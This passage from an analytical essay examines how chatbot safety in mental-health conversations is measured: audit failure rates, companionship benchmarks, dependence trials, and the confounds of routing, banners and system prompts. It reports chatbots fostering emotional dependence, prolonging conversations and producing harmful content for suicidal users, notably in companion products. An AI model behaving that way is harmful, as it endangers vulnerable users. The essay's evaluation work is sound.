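Only 45 of the 276 conversations in the September review were true cases, which shows the base-rate problem in practice. At that time, one positive result out of four was enough to send a conversation for review. The researchers raised the threshold to three out of four in December because the psychologists couldn't keep up with the false alarms.

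Ash's model, the second layer of protection, provided crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier had missed. One user had invented a code of symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag it, but the model interpreted it correctly and provided crisis resources.

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to self-harm at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but didn't provide a hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning crisis resources, though it had provided them a week earlier and provided them again three days later. That user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone away, so a failure by this standard isn't always a bad outcome.

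The reported failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no sign of risk in 264 of those 800, and they didn't review the 456 that the classifier had already detected, which leaves 80 confirmed cases. The paper's methods section defines the main measure as a share of confirmed cases. By that definition, the rate is 3 out of 80, or 3.75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 10.6%. These 80 cases were probably harder than average, since the classifier had missed them all.

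All three failures were in September, but that is not evidence that Ash improved. If three failures fell at random among the 80 cases, all of them would be in September about 17% of the time.

### What zero failures can prove

The audit could only find failures in conversations that the judge had flagged. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who used to direct the US National Institute of Mental Health, called the results of an early version of the study reassuring but noted that nobody knew how many cases the judge had missed.

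The researchers have since addressed this with a second sample. They chose 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and had clinicians read them without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. The clinicians found six true cases, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all of them. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations.

A chatbot's failure rate can be above zero even if a sample of 600 conversations contains no failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* serves as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate (the "rule of three"). For 600 conversations, the bound is 3/600, or 0.50%.

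The 0.50% applies to all conversations, but 594 of the 600 contained no risk for Ash to miss. If 1% of conversations are true cases, as in this sample, a failure rate of 0.50% across all conversations would mean that Ash failed in half of the true cases. By the same 5% standard, six successes in six true cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in such cases. The two-sided interval that the researchers used for the judge's sensitivity would allow up to 46%. To show that Ash fails in fewer than 1% of true cases, the researchers would need 300 true cases without a failure, which means reading about 30,000 random conversations.

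The researchers also estimated between 3 and about 5.5 failures in all 20,000 conversations. That estimate assumes that Ash did as well in the cases the judge missed as in those it caught, but the missed cases may well have been subtler.

The sample also gives a rough idea of how well the classifier worked by itself. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations were true cases, the classifier missed at least 80 of about 200. But six cases are too few to be confident about the 1%. If the real share was 2%, there were about 400 true cases, and those 80 would be only a fifth of them.

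Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the company partly funded the research of a fifth. They audited Ash, a product built for mental health, using conversations from people who had agreed to share their data for research, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT or even to Ash's other users. They also did not compare Ash before and after any distress-specific tuning. They tested the general-purpose models only on benchmarks, through the API and without the safeguards in their consumer apps, so the study can't show how those apps perform in real traffic. It does show that a company can publish the number of conversations at every step without publishing the conversations.

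### Who can see the conversations?

The transcripts contain Ash users' sensitive disclosures about mental health, so Slingshot AI has not released them. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the psychologists graded the 344 conversations correctly.

Privacy rules also limit what companies can measure. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT setting for conversations that users don't want to keep. Someone who doesn't want a record of their suicidal thoughts might be especially likely to use that setting. If so, the sample would underrepresent people in distress, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that.

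Automated analysis can reduce the need for employees to read private conversations. Anthropic used a tool called Clio to study emotional conversations with Claude and published only overall patterns. It found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons. Outsiders can't tell from this percentage whether Claude resisted in the right conversations.

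Researchers outside the companies have a few substitutes for real traffic. One is the anonymized information about mental health conversations that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce. Another is WildChat, a public dataset whose creators offered people free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could stand in for OpenAI's private data. They had newer models respond to about 100,000 of its conversations, which by the rule of three gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of responses. But WildChat has few long conversations. The user wrote no more than two messages in about two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used. Also, people who know that a conversation will become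 public may not disclose suicidal thoughts in it.

Outsiders can also create accounts and test the product. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, did this with more than a dozen accounts on ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users under 18 that can alert parents to dangerous conversations. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to activate and that most of the testing may have ended before they took effect. Common Sense Media said that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and that none of them produced a timely alert. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how quickly alerts reach real parents. The usage report it released the same day included some figures from real traffic, such as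 nearly half of teenagers taking a break or ending the chat within five minutes of a reminder, but OpenAI chose which figures to publish and nobody else could check them.

Governments may be able to obtain more data. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several US states had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety. Investigators with subpoena power could ask for the failure rates behind the company's percentages and the number of conversations it graded, though they might not be free to publish the answers.

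## How is emotional dependence measured when it develops over weeks?

A grader can often recognize a suicidal disclosure from a single message. Emotional dependence is harder to score because it is a pattern in someone's life. Two people may send a chatbot similar messages every evening, one after dinner with friends and the other because the chatbot has become their only company.

OpenAI's taxonomy separates healthy engagement from attachment that harms the rest of the user's life. A grader who sees only the conversation has to infer that harm from what the user mentions, and even an explicit remark can be ambiguous. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, one participant was sad about confiding in a chatbot because she felt she had no one else to go to. She was clearly relying on it, but we can't tell from her remark whether the chatbot had displaced other people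 or she had nobody to begin with.

A chatbot's reply is easier to grade than a user's dependence over weeks. OpenAI's test score for emotional reliance, which rose from 50% to 97%, measures how often the model responds in the desired way, for example by encouraging human contact. It doesn't measure how attached users were a month later.

### Companionship benchmarks

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, built a test of how models respond to people who treat them as companions. They began with 53 detailed personal accounts from Reddit and identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot, confiding in it as a therapist, and preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote prompts imitating 31 of these behaviours. The finished test has 368 prompts in four categories:

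- assistant traits, such as a name or personality the user gives the chatbot;
- emotional investment, such as losing oneself in the conversation;
- user vulnerabilities, such as loneliness or grief;
- relationship and intimacy, such as friendship or love.

An LLM judge checks the response for behaviours that reinforce companionship or maintain a boundary. A model reinforces companionship if it agrees uncritically, talks as though it had human feelings, tries to prolong the conversation, or presents itself as better than people. It maintains a boundary if it directs the user to other people, resists being treated as a person, or states its limitations.

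Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, and all four reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. A single response can do both. When a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them, o3-mini replied that they deserved care from the people around them, but also that it was always ready to listen.

OpenAI's sample response to a user who prefers AI to people has the same mixture. It encourages human contact but also offers to be there "anytime" and ends with the question that Platformer criticized for prolonging the conversation. The offer and the question could both count as reinforcing companionship under INTIMA's definitions, so the same reply could score well on OpenAI's test and poorly on INTIMA.

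INTIMA grades the response to a single message, regardless of how long the user has been talking to the chatbot. Newer tests cover more of the interaction. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's labels to a series of disclosures by a simulated user and replaces the original single judge with three. *CompanionBench* (2026) is an interactive test in Chinese and English that is meant to distinguish useful support from mere warmth. Models designed for role-play ranked near the bottom, even though they were the most immersive. These tests can show how a chatbot treats someone who seems attached to it, but not whether it makes people attached, because simulated users have no real friendships to neglect.

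### A small group of emotional users

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of real people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 25 automated classifiers to analyse more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Five classifiers looked for broad themes such as loneliness and possible dependence. If one of these detected its theme, more specific classifiers checked for signs such as the user seeking comfort or the chatbot using a pet name.

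The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers followed a group of "power users", adding anyone who was among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on a given day. About 6,000 of them held most of their conversations in English. Most of these users rarely or never triggered a typical classifier, but the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Even a large change in this small group would barely affect an average across all users.

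Over the three months of the study, signs of emotional use stayed level or declined for most users and increased for a minority. Some decline was likely anyway, because people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the increases came from the chatbot or from events in the users' lives.

They also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses. They asked some questions directly about attachment, such as whether people would be upset to lose access to ChatGPT. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with classifier results. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, so the classifiers detect something users recognize in themselves. However, the respondents had all chosen to answer a pop-up on the website, so they may not be typical.

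### The four-week trial

The companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomized trial. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

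Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with family and friends, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with life. To measure emotional dependence, the researchers adapted questions about craving another person to cover distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

The table shows two results from one of the trial's main analyses. The voice comparison is between randomly assigned groups, after an adjustment for time spent with the chatbot. The last column is only a correlation, because participants chose how much extra time to spend. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's daily use varied.)

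| Outcome and scale | Engaging voice compared with text | One standard deviation more daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people (0–5) | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.04 | +0.04 |

These effects are small. Average dependence was 1.45 after the first week, near the bottom of the scale, and it did not rise significantly over the rest of the study. Because the researchers used that first-week score as the baseline, they would have missed any dependence that developed in the first few days.

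The effect of voice is also less certain than the paper's p-values suggest. A second analysis, which used every weekly score, found no significant difference between the randomized groups on any of the four outcomes. The standard errors in the analysis shown in the table look too small. The standard error for the engaging voice's effect on dependence is 0.020, but with 981 people split between three modes it should be about 0.044. The regression's degrees of freedom suggest that it counted each participant five times. With the larger error, the 95% interval for the engaging voice's effect (−0.11) runs from about −0.20 to −0.03. The neutral voice's effect on dependence (−0.07) would no longer be significant, but the link between heavy use and dependence still would be.

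Adjusting for time causes another problem. People assigned to the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If a voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, comparing people at equal usage removes part of the voice's effect. Phang and colleagues also acknowledge that their time estimates may undercount the minutes people spend typing, so a text user may have spent more time with the chatbot than a voice user with the same recorded time.

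The correlation with heavy use could reflect causation in either direction. Longer use was associated with a decline in contact with other people (r = −0.22), but people who had less contact at the start also used the chatbot slightly more (r = −0.09). Participants as a whole became a little less lonely and had a little less contact with people over the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year might explain both changes.

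### Making the same model warmer or colder

A later trial gives better evidence that a model's manner can cause attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to create five versions. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship with the user. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and disclosed more about itself over time.

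They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have a 5–10 minute conversation with one of these versions every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. Participants rated their experience on scales from 0 to 100.

In the first conversation, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. But attachment grew. Sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Averaged over the month, people with the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Meanwhile, participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed.

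Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking and wanting. If they are right, a developer who asks users to rate a first conversation will overestimate how much those users will enjoy a warm model later, and won't notice their growing attachment. Four weeks of use produced no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, not the warmest. Making a chatbot less effusive to reduce dependence could therefore make users more attached to it if it was originally so warm that it put them off.

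The trial tested general warmth, and most participants were not in distress, so we can't use it to judge how well distress-specific tuning works. It does show that researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a model and keep nearly nine in ten of them in the study for a month.

### When a model disappears

Some users' attachment to a chatbot becomes visible only when they lose it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users reacted so strongly that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Users campaigned again in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would end API access to GPT-4o.

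*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines posts from people who described the change as the loss of a friend. One user believed that their companion, Rui, existed only in GPT-4o: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, a Japanese user reported crying all morning.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of the new model's abilities. That seems right for Rui's owner, but other users had practical complaints, such as an English comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* about poor reasoning and contradictions. People who post about a model's retirement are likely to be among the most upset, so we can't use their posts to estimate how many users were dependent.

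The posts show that a user can have friendly, unremarkable conversations with a chatbot and still be distraught when it changes. A transcript from the previous month might not have shown how attached they were. But grief at the change doesn't prove that the attachment was harmful, and some users credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

### Do better responses mean less dependence?

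A user could become more dependent on the chatbot even if every response complied with the taxonomy. Someone could read "you deserve connection with others too" every evening, agree with it, and still spend longer with the chatbot each week. It is plausible that people will depend on the chatbot less if it encourages outside contact more often, but this is an inference from OpenAI's figures.

In the four-week trial, the text version of ChatGPT reminded people of the value of human connection in 23% of its messages. It gave these reminders and suggested social activities more often than either voice version, yet text users scored higher on dependence than voice users at equal recorded usage. Fang and colleagues did not assign the reminders at random, and text differs from voice in many other ways, so we can't conclude that the reminders were useless or harmful.

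Another problem with data from real traffic is that users can stop using the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 users are emotionally dependent on ChatGPT before an update that makes it more reserved. The table shows one possible outcome.

| After the update | People | Still dependent on a chatbot? | Counted as dependent in ChatGPT's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| Move to a companion app | 250 | Yes | No |
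| Keep using ChatGPT in a healthier way | 100 | No | No |
| Stop using chatbots and see friends more | 50 | No | No |

OpenAI would measure a 40% fall in dependent users, from 1,000 to 600. The real fall would be 15%, because 850 people would still be dependent on some chatbot. OpenAI also couldn't distinguish the 250 who moved to another app from the 50 who recovered and left, since all 300 would stop appearing in its data.

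The rate of undesired responses can be misleading in a similar way. If the people most attached to the old model leave, the remaining conversations may be easier to handle, which would lower the rate even if the model hasn't improved. If they stay and send five times as many messages, an 80% reduction in the rate would leave them with as many undesired responses as before.

### A trial that could answer the question

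To find out whether the tuning reduces dependence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the tuned or untuned model and track each person rather than each account. They would measure dependence, loneliness and contact with others before anyone used the assigned model, then again after perhaps one, three and six months. They would also ask participants about their use of other chatbots, since someone might use the assigned model for the study and confide in a different one.

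The analysis would need to include everyone under the model they were assigned, even those who stopped using it, so researchers would have to contact people outside the product, by email or phone. Leaving out those who quit can make the effect look much larger than it is. Suppose the people who finish a trial show a 6-point difference between groups, but those who dropped out would have shown none. The true average effect is 5.3 points if 89% finished, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and 2.3 points if 39% finished, as in Fang and colleagues'.

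The number of participants needed depends heavily on who they are. To detect a difference of 0.11 on the dependence scale, with the variation seen in the four-week trial and the usual 80% power, researchers would need about 420 people in each group to finish the trial. At Fang and colleagues' completion rate, they would have to recruit nearly 1,100 per group. If the tuning affected only one participant in ten, the average difference would shrink to 0.011, and about 42,000 people per group would have to finish. Recruiting people who already use chatbots heavily for emotional support would be much more practical.

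These are also the people an untuned model might harm. Phang and colleagues argue that experiments on users' emotional well-being should require informed consent. Researchers would also have to monitor participants and be ready to switch anyone who got worse to the other model, which would make the two groups more alike and the effect harder to detect. They could reduce the risk by comparing two versions that clinicians considered acceptable, though the result would apply only to the difference between those versions.

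The technical part is easier. In the four-week trial, participants used ChatGPT accounts preset to their assigned voice or text mode. OpenAI could use the same arrangement to give one group the model from before an update and the other the model from after it.

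## Was it the tuning or something else that changed?

Around the time it updated the model in October 2025, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models. Each of these changes could have made ChatGPT safer without any training. On self-harm, OpenAI itself credits the 65% reduction seen in real traffic to "additional safeguards and the improved model".

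The table lists the main rival explanations for a lower failure rate in traffic. The last column shows whether a researcher testing only the model's text through the API would detect the change.

| What changed | Effect on the failure rate in traffic | Visible in an API test? |
|---|---|---|
| Distress-specific tuning | Lower, if the tuning works | Yes |
| Routing | Lower, if the receiving model is better | No |
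| Hotline links and banners | None, unless the grader counts them as part of the response | No |
| Break reminders | Possibly lower, because shorter conversations leave less time for failures | No |
| Information added to the model's input | Lower, if the model uses it well | Only if the tester adds the same information |
| The people using the chatbot, or what they write | Higher or lower | No |
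| The detector or grader | Appears higher or lower | Only if the test uses the same grader |

Both models responded to the same conversations in OpenAI's offline tests, so banners or a change in users can't explain the gains there. But those tests can't show how much of the reduction seen in real traffic came from the model.

### Routing without tuning

Suppose half of all at-risk conversations go to Model A, which fails in 12% of them, and half go to Model B, which fails in 4%. The overall failure rate is 8%. If the developer then sends every at-risk conversation to Model B, the rate falls to 4% even though neither model has changed.

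A real router would miss some conversations. If it caught 80% of the at-risk conversations that would otherwise have gone to Model A, 10% of all at-risk conversations would still go there. The overall rate would then be 4.8%, a reduction of 40%.

Suppose the developer also tunes Model B, cutting its failure rate from 4% to 2.8%. The table shows the overall failure rate for each combination, assuming the router catches everything.

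| | Model B before tuning | Model B after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Half of at-risk conversations go to Model B | 8% | 7.4% |
| All at-risk conversations go to Model B | 4% | 2.8% |

Together, the two changes cut failures from 8% to 2.8%, a 65% reduction. The tuning accounts for 0.6 percentage points of this 5.2-point drop under the old routing and 1.2 points under the new routing, because improving Model B prevents more failures when more people use it. Either way, the tuning is responsible for less than a quarter of the drop. I chose these numbers to reach 65%, so they aren't evidence of what happened at OpenAI. They show that a 65% reduction in failures in real traffic could happen with fairly modest tuning.

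Routing can also make a good model look worse, because the conversations that Model B takes over from Model A may be harder than its usual ones. If the untuned Model B fails in 8% of the conversations it takes over and still fails in 4% of its usual ones, the overall failure rate falls from 8% to 6%, while Model B's own rate rises from 4% to 6%. A developer would therefore need to say whether a traffic figure covers the whole product or one model.

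### Are the apps safer than the models?

Most outside researchers test models through the API, so their results may miss protections that the consumer apps add. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Transluce found that, apart from resource banners, models were not generally safer in the apps.

This is a little surprising, given how many safeguards companies say they have added to their apps. It suggests that an API test of a recent model is a better guide to how the app behaves than critics of such tests assume. It also makes it less likely that hidden filters explain most of the recent improvement. However, Transluce could make this comparison only for recent models, so it could not measure how much the apps' safeguards contributed in 2025.

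Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tested Gemini and ChatGPT with sensitive statements and found systematic differences in moderation between the web interfaces and the APIs. This is consistent with the finding that apps are "not generally safer", because an app may be stricter than the API on one subject and looser on another.

The banners are easy to mistake for an improvement in the model. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response. A model may urge a user to seek support and still write the suicide-related story that the user asked for. Older models were worse because they were more likely to produce the harmful content with no safety message.

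In a hypothetical set of 100 responses to people at risk, 60 mention a crisis line and 20 contain something harmful. If the developer added a banner with a crisis line to every conversation, measured access to crisis resources would rise from 60% to 100%, but the measured rate of harmful content would stay at 20%.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. Nepal and colleagues had found a referral in all their conversations, though their scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts in the first message. Where referrals are missing, a banner could quickly provide many of them without training the chatbot.

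### Giving the model more information

A model's response depends on its input as well as its parameters. In May 2026, OpenAI changed the input by introducing what it calls safety summaries, the notes mentioned above about earlier signs of danger. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

At the same time, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use the notes more carefully and to recognize warning signs that build up within a single conversation. The table shows the improvements in safe responses on suicide and self-harm alongside those on harm to others.

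| Where the signs of danger appear | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| In separate conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The notes carry information from one conversation to another, so the gains in the first row probably came mostly from the training. Those in the second row could have come from the notes, the training or both. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to test the chatbot with neither change, with the notes alone, with the training alone and with both. Most of the benefit might depend on having the two together, as it would if safe responses were 50% with neither change, 52% with the notes alone, 51% with the training alone and 70% with both.

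OpenAI also graded the notes. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that a third of the notes were perfect and the rest had small flaws or, if the scale ran from 1 to 5, that about one in six got the lowest score and the others were perfect. The second possibility would be more worrying, since a false note could lead ChatGPT to treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger.

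An outside tester who opens a new account has no earlier conversations for ChatGPT to summarize. The tester could run the same prompts before and after the notes were introduced and correctly report no change in the responses they received, even though returning users were getting safer ones.

### What one prompt can do

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing a chatbot's context without training it. The researchers tested 18 chatbots through APIs with and without an added system prompt (instructions a model receives before the user's first message), keeping everything else the same. The prompt stated that the user was 13 to 17 years old and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, avoid fostering emotional dependence, and direct teenagers in immediate danger to crisis services.

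Twelve clinicians contributed to the design, and clinicians wrote the 106 scenarios. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges per conversation, for a total of 32,555 conversations. An LLM judge graded them against 22 criteria. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so the failure rates below are higher than they would be for single conversations.

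| Criterion | Failure rate without the prompt | Failure rate with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt cut the overall failure rate by 42%, and every chatbot improved. If a developer had added a prompt like this on the day it released a newly trained model, the prompt's effect would have looked like an effect of the training in a before-and-after comparison of the product.

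The prompt helped most where it named a behaviour to avoid, such as encouraging emotional dependence. It had no measurable effect on indirect suicide risk, probably because an instruction to respond to danger doesn't help much when the model fails to recognize it. Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they produce before replying. At the start of conversations, this reasoning mentioned a warning sign without treating it as a safety concern in 30% of the cases that Mock and colleagues examined. When the reasoning identified a risk but didn't include all the actions the rubric required, 58% of the replies failed, compared with 66% when it missed the risk and 14% when it identified the risk and included every required action. These percentages are approximate because a language model assigned the labels and saved reasoning may leave out part of what produced a reply.

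OpenAI's October results are similar, with a much larger improvement on emotional reliance than on self-harm. SAFE-Teen shows that a prompt alone can produce a large gain on emotional dependence. We should therefore know whether the August and October models used the same system prompt before crediting all of OpenAI's gain on emotional reliance to training.

Mock and colleagues also found that many of the chatbots' responses had improved only from "fail" to "partly met". On emotional dependence, partly met responses rose from 42% to 67%. If these percentages have the same base as the failure rates, fully met responses rose from 4% to 18%. By OpenAI's standard of full compliance, the prompt would then have reduced undesired responses by 15%, from 96% to 82%, whereas by SAFE-Teen's own standard it reduced failures by 72%.

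In the same study, failure rates also depended on how the user replied. The researchers ran each conversation up to a certain point, copied it, and continued the copies with different replies from the teenager. Without the prompt, the chatbots' failure rate on emotional dependence was 17.6 percentage points higher when the teenager declined outside help than when they accepted it. With the prompt, the difference was 1.6 points. When the teenager pushed back against a chatbot's limits, the failure rate on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 points without the prompt and 9.9 with it. If users became more insistent after an update, a chatbot's failure rate could rise even though the model was no worse.

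I trust the comparison between the two conditions more than the failure rates. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 that involved grading a response, its alpha was 0.66, slightly below the 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues treated as the minimum for reliable agreement. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were believable. Developers also keep many of their real prompts for young users secret, so the prompt in the study is an approximation.

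### Comparing finished products

Unlike SAFE-Teen, MIRROR-Eval tests products through their public interfaces. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated 20-turn conversations, divided equally among eight configurations of six products. The simulated users were either having suicidal thoughts or already planning suicide. Most of the team works at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

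An LLM judge looked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including validating harmful beliefs and displacing human contact. The table shows how often it found five or more instances in a conversation.

| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
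| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters used the same model, so any differences between them should come from the characters' instructions and not from training. "Therapist" did 7.5 percentage points worse than "Best Friend", a gap that could be chance with 120 conversations each. All three were at least 68 points worse than GPT-5.5. That larger gap may come from the models' training, but it may also come from the rest of Character.AI's product, including any general instructions and filters that the company applies to all its characters. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of training from those of system prompts, product design or other controls.

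The instructions may also have effects that this measure does not capture. When the user moved from suicidal thoughts to planning, the average number of harmful instances rose from 10.6 to 21.2 for "Best Friend" and from 12.2 to 17.9 for "Therapist". Six experts reviewed the definitions in the rubric but did not check the judge's grades, so the exact counts deserve some caution. Grading errors are less likely to explain differences as large as those between Character.AI and Claude.

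Companies that make companion chatbots update them without publishing version numbers. A researcher who repeated MIRROR-Eval next year might find that Character.AI had become much safer but be unable to tell whether the company had trained a new model or rewritten the chatbot's instructions.

Rival products don't provide a simple control group either. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), published less than four weeks after OpenAI's October figures, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It noted improvements in the chatbots' handling of explicit suicide and self-harm content but still judged them unsafe for the full range of conditions that affect young people. If several companies are improving their chatbots at once, comparing ChatGPT with Gemini will understate the effect of OpenAI's own changes.

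Common Sense Media's October 2026 tests of ChatGPT's teen accounts, described earlier, found late or missing parental alerts. Fixing the alerts would make the product safer without improving the chatbot's responses.

### Designs that isolate the tuning

The simplest way to isolate the effect of the tuning is to give the old and new models identical inputs, with the same system prompt, notes and settings. The tester needs access to both versions, which is a problem once a developer has retired the old one. This design also can't measure how users respond, because the inputs stay the same whatever the model writes.

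In a randomized release, the developer would assign real users' accounts at random to the old or new model during the same weeks and show both groups the same banners, reminders and notes. News coverage or a change of season would then affect both groups equally. The October figures include no such comparison, although OpenAI ran A/B tests when it released GPT-5.1.

Routing complicates a randomized release. If a router sends at-risk conversations from both groups to the same safer model, the groups receive the same treatment in the very conversations the developer wants to compare. The developer would also need tuned and untuned versions of the receiving model.

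The tuning may also change which conversations a detector flags. If the new model asks about suicide more directly, more users may disclose suicidal thoughts, and the flagged conversations in the two groups will no longer be alike. Grading only the response to each person's first at-risk message in the trial would reduce this problem, because the model has had less opportunity by then to influence what the person writes.

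When a developer can't randomize, it can stagger the release. Suppose some countries get the new model four weeks before the others. During those weeks, the failure rate falls from 10% to 5% in the early countries and from 10% to 8% in the others, which still use the old model. The tuning can't have caused the 2-point fall in the late countries. If the early countries would have had the same fall without the update, the update reduced their rate from 8% to 5%. That is a 38% reduction, instead of the 50% that a before-and-after comparison would suggest. The estimate fails if the two groups' failure rates would have diverged anyway, or if the developer introduced new hotline links on the same schedule as the model.

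Any comparison between two periods also needs the same detector and grader in both. In the audit of Ash, the number of flagged conversations fell from 576 to 224 after the researchers raised the threshold, which could be mistaken for a large drop in the number of users in distress. A developer that improves its grader can still make a fair comparison by using the new grader on stored responses from both periods.

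Keeping the detector and grader fixed still leaves the other explanations open. For example, routing alone could account for a 50% reduction that a developer measured this way.

Outsiders can test the old and new models on identical inputs if the old one is still available, but only the company can randomize or stagger a release. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that only the user and the platform can see a chatbot conversation, so outside auditors may have to ask users to donate their conversations. These would show the responses people received, but not necessarily which model or hidden instructions produced them. Belli, who helped develop VERA-MH and used to work at Twitter, also warns that companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time, as Twitter did when it ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023.

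### Is it right to withhold a safer model?

The objection to a randomized or staggered release is that it will leave some suicidal users with the old model. If the developer believes that the new model is safer, it is knowingly giving those users a worse one, probably without their consent, and the consequences could be irreversible.

The main reply is that the developer may not know that the new model is safer. Medical researchers justify randomized trials in the same way, by pointing to genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. An update might reduce harmful replies but also put people off by referring them to a hotline too quickly. Releasing it to everyone at once is also an experiment, but it has no comparison group that could reveal a mistake.

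The strength of this argument depends on the evidence available before release. In OpenAI's difficult test cases on psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 27% to 92%. I think it would be hard to defend leaving people with the old model for months after a result like that. On self-harm intent, the improvement OpenAI first reported disappeared when it published new scores 16 days later, so there was real uncertainty about whether the new model was better.

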